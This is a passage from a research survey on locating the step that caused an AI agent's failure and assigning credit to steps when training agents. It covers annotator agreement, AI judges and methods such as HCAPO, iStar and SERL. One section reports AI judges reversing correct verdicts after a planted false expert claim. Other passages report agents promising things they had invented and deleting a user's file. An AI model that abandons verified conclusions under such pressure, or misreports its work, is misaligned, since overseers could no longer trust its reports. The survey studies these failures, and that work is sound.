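For Who&When, three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked each label as certain or uncertain. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, labeling 10,000 runs would take roughly 4,600 hours. The experts also have to check facts outside the log. For example, if an agent failed to find something on a website, the expert has to visit the site to see whether it was there.

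The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until everyone agreed, and then each expert reviewed some of another's labels. Most runs therefore started with a single expert's label, which the reviewer could see.

Identifying the cause of a failure also depends on what the annotators can see. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues reviewed these logs and judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. TraceElephant includes the missing inputs.

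Its three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step in the first round. Alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators who picked steps at random would disagree 95% of the time. If any difference in the chosen step counts as a full disagreement, an alpha of 0.64 means that the study's annotators disagreed about 34% of the time. The researchers say that they distributed the runs evenly among the annotators, but alpha requires at least two labels for the same run, and they don't say how many runs had them.

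*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents TrajErrBench, a collection of 400 failed customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 86 failed coding runs averaging 120 steps. Three annotators labeled every run. They named the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, the phase of work in which it occurred (such as planning or reasoning), and what it contradicted (such as the user's instructions or an earlier observation). The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and the percentage of annotator pairs that chose the same label.

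| Label | Customer service, kappa | Customer service, pairs | Coding, kappa | Coding, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Phase of work | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| What it contradicted | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

The annotators agreed more often on which step was wrong than on what was wrong with it. This matters for training because two people can both blame step 6 while one wants the agent to reread the user's instructions and the other wants it to look at more invoices.

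A pilot study by the same team suggests why long runs are difficult. Three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs from earlier collections and found 381, almost eight per run. Of the errors that were not the labeled cause, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31%, about two per run, still affected later steps, and the rest made no difference. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on whether the error was repaired, affected later steps, or made no difference. Experts looking for a decisive step have to make both judgments, since they need to rule out errors that the agent repaired. Each run also had about two lasting errors besides the labeled cause, which is a reason to label a set of steps rather than a single one.

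### Disagreement that the figures leave out

The coding figures in the table leave out 24 of Qi and colleagues' 110 coding runs, because no two annotators chose the same step in those runs. In each of the remaining 86, either all three pairs of annotators agree or only one pair does, so an average agreement of 66.7% means that all three annotators agreed in half of them. With the 24 runs included, agreement between pairs falls to about 52%, and all three annotators agreed in only 43 of 110 runs. A developer who collects one label per run for coding tasks of this length can expect a second annotator to choose a different step about half the time.

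Other teams remove unclear cases before labeling. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, report a kappa of 0.78 between two annotators who independently labeled 102 failed coding runs. The team started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks or with tests for requirements that the task never mentioned, which left 364. They then kept only runs that failed exactly one test. Several failed tests can point to separate mistakes, which would make it hard to name one earliest cause. The kappa therefore applies to runs with a single failed test, which made up fewer than a third of the 364.

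Their guideline also helps annotators agree by telling them to blame the step where the agent settles on a wrong direction, not an earlier step where it is still considering several. If the invoice agent had suspected at step 6 that the dates were month-first and decided at step 9, annotators would label step 9.

Wang, Xie and Huo tested their labels on 30 randomly chosen runs. The annotators corrected the labeled step and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the labeled steps mattered. It doesn't show that they were the earliest such steps or the only ones, because making the ledger comparison at step 37 would also make the invoice run succeed. A corrected plan may also give the agent much of the solution. Since an agent can behave differently on each attempt, some runs might have succeeded without any correction. Restarting the runs from the same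 point with the original step in place would show how many.

The final TraceElephant labels are unanimous because the annotators kept talking until they agreed, which also hides disagreement. Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept their annotators' disagreements in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

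These percentages aren't directly comparable with the agreement on a single step. An expert who marks many steps will include many that nobody else marked, even if all three experts would choose the same worst one. In and colleagues also found real disagreement about how the agents should have worked. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. More discussion might get these two to agree on a label, but it wouldn't make either strategy wrong. In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by how many experts marked them. For the invoice run, a developer might see three votes for step 6 and one for step 37, and could blame the two steps to different degrees.

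### Suggestions from models

Language models often suggest a step before the human annotators decide. For TrajErrBench, three models were given each run and details of why it had failed. Each model suggested a step, and the annotators saw all three suggestions. The table shows how often each model's suggestion matched the final label.

| Model | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
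| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

The annotators evidently didn't copy any one model every time, but they may still have chosen among the models' suggestions without looking much further. GPT-5.4 alone matched 55.8% of the coding labels, so at most 44% of the coding runs, and possibly none, have a label that no model suggested. For customer service, the maximum is 23%.

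A match doesn't prove influence either, because a good model and a careful annotator will often find the same mistake independently. Distinguishing influence from independent agreement would have required a group of annotators who saw no suggestions. The suggestions may also have inflated the agreement between annotators, since all three people on a run saw the same ones.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, relied on suggestions even more. They labeled 1,243 failed runs of agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. The runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, and the team thought reading each one in full without guidance would be too slow. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed regions where the error might be, and one of four annotators, all members of the research team, then accepted, corrected or rejected the proposals. Only one person labeled each run, so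 the study could not measure how often another annotator would have chosen a different step.

The annotators recorded some of their uncertainty by marking, along with the critical step, the shortest stretch of messages that contained every equally defensible choice. These stretches averaged 4.3 messages. A stretch can represent doubt about neighboring steps, but not a choice between step 6 and step 37. The team also discarded 431 of its initial 1,674 wrong answers, in some cases because several independent errors had mattered about equally.

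In other datasets, people never see most of the labels. The training set in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,496 failed runs. Three AI judges settled the labels for 1,112 of them by vote, and people reviewed only the other 384. A model trained on these labels learns mostly which steps the AI judges consider decisive.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a better safeguard. A second annotator labeled records that included 150 failures reported on GitHub, without seeing the earlier labels or the models' output. The study also reports agreement between people separately from agreement between people and models. It classifies failures by type and doesn't locate the steps that caused them, but the same procedure would work for steps. A more direct test would show some annotators a wrong suggestion. For the invoice run, half the annotators could see step 22, the harmless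 deletion, as the suggested cause, and the other half could see no suggestion. Any increase in the share of annotators who blamed step 22 in the first group would measure the suggestion's influence.

### Known failures and unexplained successes

The experts who named decisive steps knew that the run had failed. The TrajErrBench annotators also saw which tests or requirements the agent had failed, and Liang and colleagues' annotators saw the correct answer, although they were told not to use it to justify a label. Outcome bias becomes a problem if a developer uses these labels to judge the quality of the agent's decisions.

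A definition can provide some protection against hindsight bias. Yeh and colleagues count a step only if it was wrong given what the agent had seen. If the invoice agent had good reason to guess that the date was month-first, step 6 wouldn't count. The run might then have no contributing step, which would be correct if the agent was just unlucky. Annotators who know the total is wrong may still find it hard to accept that nobody made a mistake.

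At least one study, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), hid the result from its annotator. The annotator judged 60 episodes of agent behavior from files whose contents and identifiers did not reveal the correct answer, deciding whether to intervene and what type of failure had occurred. These verdicts agreed with an automatic rule at a kappa of 0.90, or 0.79 before the annotator corrected three keystroke errors. So people can judge some failures well without knowing the result. But the study compared the annotator with a rule, not another person, and deciding whether to intervene may be easier than choosing one step out of 40.

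*How2Everything* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for written how-to instructions. Raters had to decide whether a set of instructions contained a critical failure at all. When agreement required the same location for the first failure, alpha was only 0.307. Errors may be harder to locate without a known failure to trace back from, though instructions differ from agent runs in many other ways.

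In the step-labeling studies, experts also identify only the step that caused a failure. Developers who train on thumbs-up ratings need to know which steps deserve credit for a success, and they can't find out by asking which steps the success depended on. In a successful invoice run, the agent has to open the folder, read every date, add the amounts and report the total. A serious enough mistake at any of these steps would have made the run fail, so nearly all of them count as necessary.

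Some studies come closer to labeling the steps that cause success. In and colleagues gave their annotators instructions for runs with correct answers, but still told them to mark only the wrong steps. Experts labeled every step of a run for AgentProcessBench, and these labels can show that a step was sound but not how much it contributed to the result. To label successes, experts would probably have to compare a run with what the agent usually does. If the agent normally guesses the date format and gets the total wrong, but this time looked for an invoice dated 25/03 before sorting the others, that search deserves most of the credit. Opening the folder was just as necessary, but the agent does that in every run.

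## Experiments with AI judges that see or do not see the result

Developers increasingly replace human raters with an AI judge, a language model that evaluates an agent's run or its steps. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded but Not Immune* that developers do this because agents now produce more runs than people can grade, and many runs are so long and technical that only an expert could follow them.

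AI judges are also easier to experiment on than people. Someone who has seen the wrong invoice total can't forget it, so researchers who study outcome bias often have to compare different people. But they can send the same model the first six steps of a run in one query and all 40 in another, and neither answer influences the other.

### Asking about success or about help

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied both what a judge saw and the question it had to answer. Their main test used ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The judge scored one action at a time from 0 to 1, after seeing either the whole run or only the part up to and including that action. The researchers hid explicit success labels, but the later steps often reveal how a task turned out.

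One question asked how likely the agent was to complete the task if it took this action and then carried on as usual. The other was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" Its instructions added that later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress and later success doesn't make a detour useful.

To check the answers, the researchers used the game's records of 462 runs to identify actions that achieved a subgoal and actions that changed nothing. JEV is a commercial model that returns scores and choices instead of text. The table shows its average scores when it saw the whole run.

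| Action | Will the task succeed? | Did the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changes nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a single run, JEV scored useful actions 0.36 higher than useless ones when asked about help, but only 0.05 higher when asked about success. The five other models in the study also separated the two kinds of action better when asked about help.

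This is because, once the judge has seen the whole run, the answer to whether the task succeeded is the same for every step. If the invoice total is wrong, an accurate judge gives all 40 steps a low score. Whether a step helped varies from step to step, and the judge needs to see the later steps to tell. For example, the misread date at step 6 looks harmless until an invoice is missing from the March list.

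In one run, the agent put a mug in the cabinet before heating it, then had to take it out again and use the microwave. JEV answered the question about help repeatedly, with more of the run visible each time, and the later steps changed its judgment.

| Action | Run up to the action | Plus its immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the unheated mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
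| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Seeing the immediate result made the judgment worse, because the mug was now where the user wanted it. Only the rest of the run showed why the agent needed the microwave. Even after seeing the whole run, JEV scored placing the mug too early higher than walking to the microwave, so the mistake was not fully corrected.

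### Training on the judge's scores

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model. They added them to the credit that GRPO gives every step of a run:

credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × (the step's score − the group's mean score)

They repeated the training with each combination of question and visible steps in both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows how often the trained models completed their tasks.

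| What JEV saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards alone, no JEV scores | none | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The wording made a difference of 13.6 points in ALFWorld when JEV saw the whole run. It made little difference when JEV saw only part of the run, because a forecast of success could still vary from step to step.

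The scores change the credit only slightly. A gap of 0.36 between a useful and a useless step shrinks to 0.18 after multiplying by 0.5, which is small next to the −1.73 that every step of the failed invoice run received. But the outcome credit of a useless step tends to cancel out over good and bad runs, while the 0.18 gap has the same sign in nearly all of them. When the judge is asked about success, the gap is only 0.025, and the scores mostly repeat the outcome reward.

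Repetition explains why the question about success added nothing in ALFWorld, but not why the result fell from 72.8% with outcome rewards alone to 69.3%. This drop may be chance. The 72.8% figure comes from another team's paper and has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the training itself. In WebShop, the result with the same question was 11.5 points higher than with outcome rewards, so the question's scores must have contained some useful information there.

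JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. A judge doesn't have to be good at a task to teach it, and neither did the people who trained the bowling agents. No run in these experiments had more than 30 actions, so it is still unknown whether the method works for long runs.

### Naming the decisive step

In other studies, a judge names the step that caused a failure, and researchers compare its answer with a human label. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested models on the failed runs in Who&When. In their best method, GPT-4o read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. It named the labeled step 14.2% of the time, averaged over short and long runs and over tests where it did and did not see the correct answer to the task. Chen and colleagues later did better on TraceElephant with a judge that could search the log, and better still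 when the judge could also rerun the agents.

| Runs and method | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| Who&When, long runs | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| TraceElephant, searching the log | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, also rerunning the agents | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Having the correct answer helped in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth the difference was about one run out of 58. On the short runs, GPT-4o without the answer did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 19.1% of the time.

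Chen and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% when it could not see the agents' inputs or the description of the system, but by only about 4 points when it could not see the correct answer. Neither study tested judges that were unaware of the result, because a judge asked to name the cause of a failure knows that there was one.

By late 2026, models were more accurate. Jin and colleagues report that models reading the log step by step reached 30% to 32% on the short Who&When runs and 17% to 21% on the long ones. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached 44.4% on the short runs with a method that starts from a description of the failure and traces the error back. With the best of five models for each set of runs, the method reached 51.6% on the short runs and 31.0% on the long ones. The best model on the short runs came fourth on the long ones, and Jiang,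 Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy. The labels also limit what can be concluded from these figures, since a content filter had cut short many of the long runs.

SIRCA can also start from a user's complaint. In one example from the paper, an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40, reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user replies that the configuration specifies 42. The user is reacting to step 20, but SIRCA should find step 5, where the error began. In a test on 50 telecommunications runs with real complaints, SIRCA's AI judge found at least one of the labeled causes in 47.3% of the runs, and on average only 19.6% of the steps it named were correct.

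High scores can also be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a collection of agents' runs into which researchers had inserted errors. A simple classifier that judged each step separately by its words found the error in 95% to 100% of the runs from two systems. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of the runs from one of them. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The trained models had learned to rely on where the agent's reasoning stopped.

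Xu and Gao also report a test on 55 failures that agents had produced on their own. The judge read each run one turn at a time and had to say when a failure had occurred. GPT-4.1 identified the right turn in 54.5% of these runs, and the word-based classifier in 20.0%. A judge can therefore sometimes find the mistake before seeing the result, although these runs may be easier than those in Who&When.

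### Restarting the agent to check the judge

Two studies from October 2026 compared judges' answers with what the agent did after a restart, not with human labels. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed coding runs to measure how its chance of success changed. They define the decisive step as the one where that chance falls most. Four judges gave 188 answers, and only 7 named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the judges named, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all.

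The judges did poorly partly because the exact step is hard to identify. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and simulations suggest that even the researchers' procedure, with an average of 276 restarts per run, finds the exact step only 28% of the time. This difficulty explains less well the judges' answers on ten successful runs, where the newest two, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each reported a mistake in eight. A person with a software background, who didn't know the outcomes, reported a mistake in only one of the ten. But that person's labels for failed runs weren't reliable either, since the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten labeled steps that the researchers tested.

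*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared judging a run after it ended with judging it live. The agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online store. In the first version, a judge saw the complete run, including that it had failed, and replaced one action, and the agent continued from there. With the best of 13 models, the agent succeeded 51.3 percentage points more often than when it continued from its original action. In the live version, the judge couldn't see how the run would end and could replace one irreversible action before the agent took it.

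GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best judges when it reviewed runs afterward, but it was the weakest of the five that Canale and Soulis tested live. On the same runs, its corrections gained 14.5 points less when it judged live than when it judged afterward. Knowing about the failure and seeing the later steps probably explain some of the difference, but the live judge also had fewer places to intervene.

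### Judges that read only the final reply

To save time, a developer may give the judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such a judge on a simulated customer-support desk by inserting single faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, did not change the reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical.

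The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging all the faults of these four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the extra text. When the judge saw every step but only had to assess the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the originals, compared with 100 points when it checked each step. The judge still often missed faults in the reply itself, such as promises that the agent had invented. These were short scripted runs with obvious faults, so the judge probably wouldn't get a perfect score on a coding agent's runs.

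A judge that reads only the reply can't object to the deleted file in the invoice run. Even if the agent had never restored the file, this judge would find nothing wrong as long as the report looked right, and training on its ratings would not teach a model to be careful with files.

Developers can also hide the result for only some runs. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), the judge saw which tests a failed run had failed but didn't see that a successful run had passed, so it couldn't call a run clean merely because it passed. Hiding the passes makes sense, but a judge that sees a failure may search harder for faults, which could exaggerate the difference between failed and successful runs. The researchers had the judge reassess twenty failed runs without the result, which is a sensible check.

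### A false verdict in the prompt

A misleading hint can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can verify the result itself. Brown and colleagues tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They recorded each judge's verdict, then asked again after adding a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the added sentence reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the run as a failure.

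In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. These judges made harmful reversals slightly more often when they had investigated for longer. A false claim of failure usually did more damage than a false claim of success. Confident wording had a stronger effect than hedged wording, and stating that an error was present had a much stronger effect than asking the judge to check for one.

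This is a risk for developers who show an AI judge a user's thumbs down and ask which step went wrong. If the user clicked because of the deleted file and the total was right, the judge may still look for a calculation error and report one. A safer prompt would ask whether the total is correct before mentioning the rating. Warning the judge may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied the influence of earlier scores left in a judge's prompt. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that influence in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried both. Brown and colleagues' countermeasures prevented some harmful reversals, but also prevented helpful ones, in which a true note would have corrected a wrong verdict.

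### Human raters and AI judges

People rate the same decision lower when they know it turned out badly, which suggests hiding the result from them. But AI judges recognize useful steps better when they can see what followed. These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose again that 90% of the company's suppliers write the month first and the agent had no way to check the date format at step 6.

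| Question about step 6 | What the judge should see | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a good decision, given what the agent knew? | steps 1 to 6 | yes |
| Did it help to produce the right total? | the whole run | no |
| Would correcting it have made the total right? | the whole run, and ideally a restart from step 6 | yes |

Liu and colleagues didn't ask their judges the first question, which people answered in the experiments on outcome bias. They also didn't show the judges the same action followed by a good ending in one version and a bad ending in the other. We therefore can't tell from their results whether AI judges have outcome bias.

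Tests on AI judges also can't show how people would respond to the same wording. A judge receives the whole log as text, while a person may skim it, forget step 6 by the end, or be annoyed after waiting ten minutes for the agent. Models may have picked up human biases from the human writing they learn from, but finding the same bias in models and people wouldn't show that it has the same cause. The person in Shen and colleagues' study behaved quite differently from the newest models on successful runs, but one person is very little evidence. No AI judge can establish what a particular user had in mind when clicking thumbs down, because the log may not contain it.

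Researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment with people. Four groups of raters would score three steps of the invoice run: opening the folder, misreading the dates and deleting the file. Each group would see either the whole log or only the log up to the step being scored, and would answer either the success question or the help question. If people respond as the models did, raters who see the whole log will give all three steps similarly low scores for success, but will score opening the folder well above the other two for help.

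## Training experiments that place credit differently

A developer can apply a thumbs down equally to all 40 steps of the invoice run, only to the last step, or more to some steps than others. Researchers test how much this choice matters by training copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only how they assign credit to the steps.

### Every attempt or only the last

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on grade-school math problems. After a wrong answer, the model received one fixed sentence telling it that the answer was wrong or in the wrong form and that it should try again. The researchers call this human feedback, but it came from an automatic check of the answer. They compared three rules:

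- Every attempt gets the same credit, depending on whether the last one was right.
- Only the last attempt gets credit.
- Every attempt gets the same credit, but the reward shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

Under the third rule, a model that finds the right answer on attempt t earns

reward = 1 / log₂(t + 1)

That is 1 on the first attempt, 0.63 on the second and 0.32 on the eighth. This rule makes long runs worth less but, unlike discounting, doesn't give late attempts more credit than early ones in the same run.

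The researchers also trained a model that had one attempt per problem and never saw the feedback. When they tested every model with up to eight attempts and feedback between them, this model did about as well as the others. On eight separate attempts without feedback, it did better than the models trained under the first two rules, and the third rule narrowed the gap. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable next token, so the eight separate attempts were probably almost identical. If so, this test mainly shows that training with retries made first attempts worse.

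On both tests, giving every attempt equal credit worked better than crediting only the last one. Liu, Song and colleagues found this surprising, because every attempt before the last in a successful run is wrong, and equal credit reinforces them all. Equal credit may work better because it also uses more of the information in failed runs. After eight wrong answers, it penalizes all eight instead of only the last.

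They attribute the small gains to the task. A model that gets a math problem wrong can start again from the problem, and its earlier attempts provide little information except that one answer is wrong. The feedback sentence doesn't show where the calculation went wrong either. An invoice agent depends much more on its earlier steps because its total comes from the list of invoices it has built. These results are therefore little help in deciding which of its steps should get credit.

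### Turns shortly before a reward

Earlier turns matter more in *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where an agent talks to a user played by a language model. In one game, the agent asks questions to find out what the user is thinking of. Fixed rules determine when the agent has made progress and earned a reward. The researchers varied how the rewards add up to a score for the run and how much credit each turn gets. The last two columns show the average score of a smaller and a larger model over eight kinds of task.

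| Score of the run | Credit of each turn | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all rewards | equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Early rewards count for more | equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Early rewards count for more | higher for turns shortly before a reward | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Early rewards count for more | depends on the turn's own reward | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Equal credit did best for both models, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the run's score made a larger difference than changing the credit of its turns. Qian and colleagues point out that a rule favoring turns close to a reward fails to credit earlier progress. When they gave each turn only the reward it earned itself, training quickly collapsed. They explain that a good question earns no immediate reward, even if it rules out half of the possible answers.

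### From labeled steps to estimated credit

The first experiments to compare outcome supervision, which scores the final answer, with process supervision, which scores the steps, used math problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two produced about the same share of correct answers on grade-school problems, but that feedback on steps helped reduce errors in the reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that, on harder problems, a reward model trained on people's step labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers.

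Labels of this kind are expensive, so newer methods estimate each step's credit from the results of whole runs or from what the agent's actions lead to. Zhang counts 47 credit-assignment methods for language models published between 2024 and early 2026. The three below add to or adjust the credit a run gets for its outcome.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Ramesh, He and colleagues measured how much knowing the outcome changes the probability of an action, which requires a model that can predict these probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model for this. The method, HCAPO, gives the model the situation at each step and the successful outcome, then calculates the probability the model assigns to the action the agent took. This adds only about 8% to the training time because the model doesn't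 generate any text.

hindsight ratio = probability of the action, given the successful outcome / average of these probabilities over the run

HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the run's score, compares the result with the rest of the group, and adds a weighted version to the GRPO credit. For example, if an invoice run succeeds, the model, given that outcome, might assign a probability of 0.9 to opening another invoice to check the date format and 0.3 to listing the folder a second time. If the average over the run is 0.6, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The format check gets extra credit. The listing would lose credit, but HCAPO cancels deductions in successful runs, so the listing keeps its GRPO credit.

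The average in this formula replaces the probability the action had before anyone knew the outcome, which is hard to calculate for free text. This shortcut favors predictable steps. Opening the invoice folder has a probability close to 1 with or without knowledge of the outcome, so its ratio should be 1. If the average is 0.6, HCAPO gives it a ratio of about 1.6.

HCAPO is also better at finding steps to praise than steps to blame. If a failed run scores 0, multiplying that score by each step's ratio gives 0 for every step, so after a thumbs down the ratio can't distinguish misreading the dates from opening the folder.

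### Implicit step rewards

The method iStar can single out bad steps in failed runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model alongside the agent, using pairs of better and worse runs on the same task. The second model learns to make the actions in the better run more probable and those in the worse run less probable. Each step then gets a reward:

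step reward = 0.05 × log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent's previous version)

An action gets 0.035 if the second model assigns it twice the probability the agent did, and −0.035 if it assigns half. The method rescales these numbers within the group and adds them to the outcome credit. If misread dates occur mostly in failed runs, the second model should assign them a lower probability, and step 6 will lose credit even in a successful run.

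Calculating step credit separately from outcome credit seems to help. In single training runs on WebShop, a simulated store, training with outcome rewards alone gave a 76.6% success rate. Adding the step rewards to each trajectory's score before comparing trajectories raised the rate to 81.3%. Calculating the two kinds of credit separately instead raised it to 89.1%.

The pairs can come from human preferences as well as automatic checks. With human preferences, iStar would also learn the raters' mistakes, as a reward model trained on comparisons does. If raters wrongly blame the deletion for the total, the agent would lose credit at step 22.

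### Selective hindsight distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate the probabilities of another, called the teacher. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that is given information about what happened after each action, which the agent didn't have when it acted. Copying such a teacher can train the agent to rely on information it won't have. The paper's method, SERL, therefore uses the teacher mostly to change the size of the credit.

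SERL weights each action in a successful run by the teacher's probability divided by the agent's, and uses the inverse in a failed run. Suppose the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, and the teacher, which sees the resulting error message, assigns the action half the probability the agent did. The action then gets half the credit if the run succeeds and twice the blame if it fails, before SERL limits how far the weight can move. The weight is always positive, so a harmless step in a failed run still gets some blame. SERL applies the weights only to the text of the action, not to the reasoning before it, and phases them out during training. It also keeps a small amount of direct imitation.

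The researchers tested what the teacher should see. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld, the game of household tasks, and in WebShop.

| What the teacher saw | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The immediate response to the action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| The rest of the run | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| The immediate response and a successful run | 90.4% | 81.3% |
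| The immediate response, a successful run and the rest of the run | 76.1% | 77.0% |

Giving SERL more of the later steps often made its results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of a run contains many consequences that don't come from the action being judged. But both environments respond to most mistakes immediately. When the invoice agent misreads a date, it gets no error message, and the invoice only goes missing later. The immediate response would be of little use in that case, and SERL might need the later steps that made its results worse here.

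### Step credit compared with equal credit

All three studies trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, so their scores look comparable.

| Method | WebShop, equal credit | WebShop, step credit | ALFWorld, equal credit | ALFWorld, step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 66.1% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| iStar | 77.4% | 86.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SERL | 64.1% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 90.0% |

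Step credit scored higher than equal credit in every comparison, but the table can't show which of the three methods is best. The scores for equal credit differ by up to 13 points between studies, which is more than HCAPO or iStar gained on WebShop. The iStar study used a close relative of GRPO for its equal-credit score, and GRPO itself reached 80.1% there. That study also reported each method's best result during training, while Tan and colleagues took their equal-credit scores from an earlier paper.

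Qian and colleagues found no benefit from treating turns differently, but their rules used only a turn's own reward and how soon a reward followed. HCAPO, iStar and SERL also use what the agent did at each step, which is probably why they do better than equal credit.

Automatic checks decided whether the agents succeeded in ALFWorld, WebShop and the math problems. An automatic check doesn't mark a run down because the agent deleted a file and then restored it, so these experiments can't show how the methods cope with raters' errors. iStar also trained agents for SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which GPT-4o, not a human, rates from 0 to 10 how well an agent reached its goal. On the hard situations, iStar raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are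 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

People labeled steps in the mathematics studies, but whether a calculation step is correct is much less a matter of opinion than whether an agent should have deleted a file. To test the effect of raters' errors, a study would have to train agents on the same human judgments of agents' runs, varying only which steps get the credit.

### How often users correct agents

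Users' corrections are a plentiful source of human judgments. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 16,000 sessions, half from a company's own assistant and half from two public collections, including SWE-chat. Users wrote more than one message in 75.9% of sessions, and in 38.7% of those they corrected the agent at least once. In 36.0% of cases, the correction came right after a step where the agent used a tool.

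The other 64% came after steps without a tool, presumably mostly messages to the user. The mistakes weren't necessarily in those messages. If the invoice user objects to the wrong total, the correction follows the report at step 40, but the agent made the mistake at step 6, while reading files.

These percentages are rough because the researchers searched for words such as "wrong", "fix" and "try again". A request to fix the next bug would count as a correction, but "the total should be 4,120" would not. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues counted pushback in 45.7% of individual turns in SWE-chat, so a keyword search may miss a lot of pushback.

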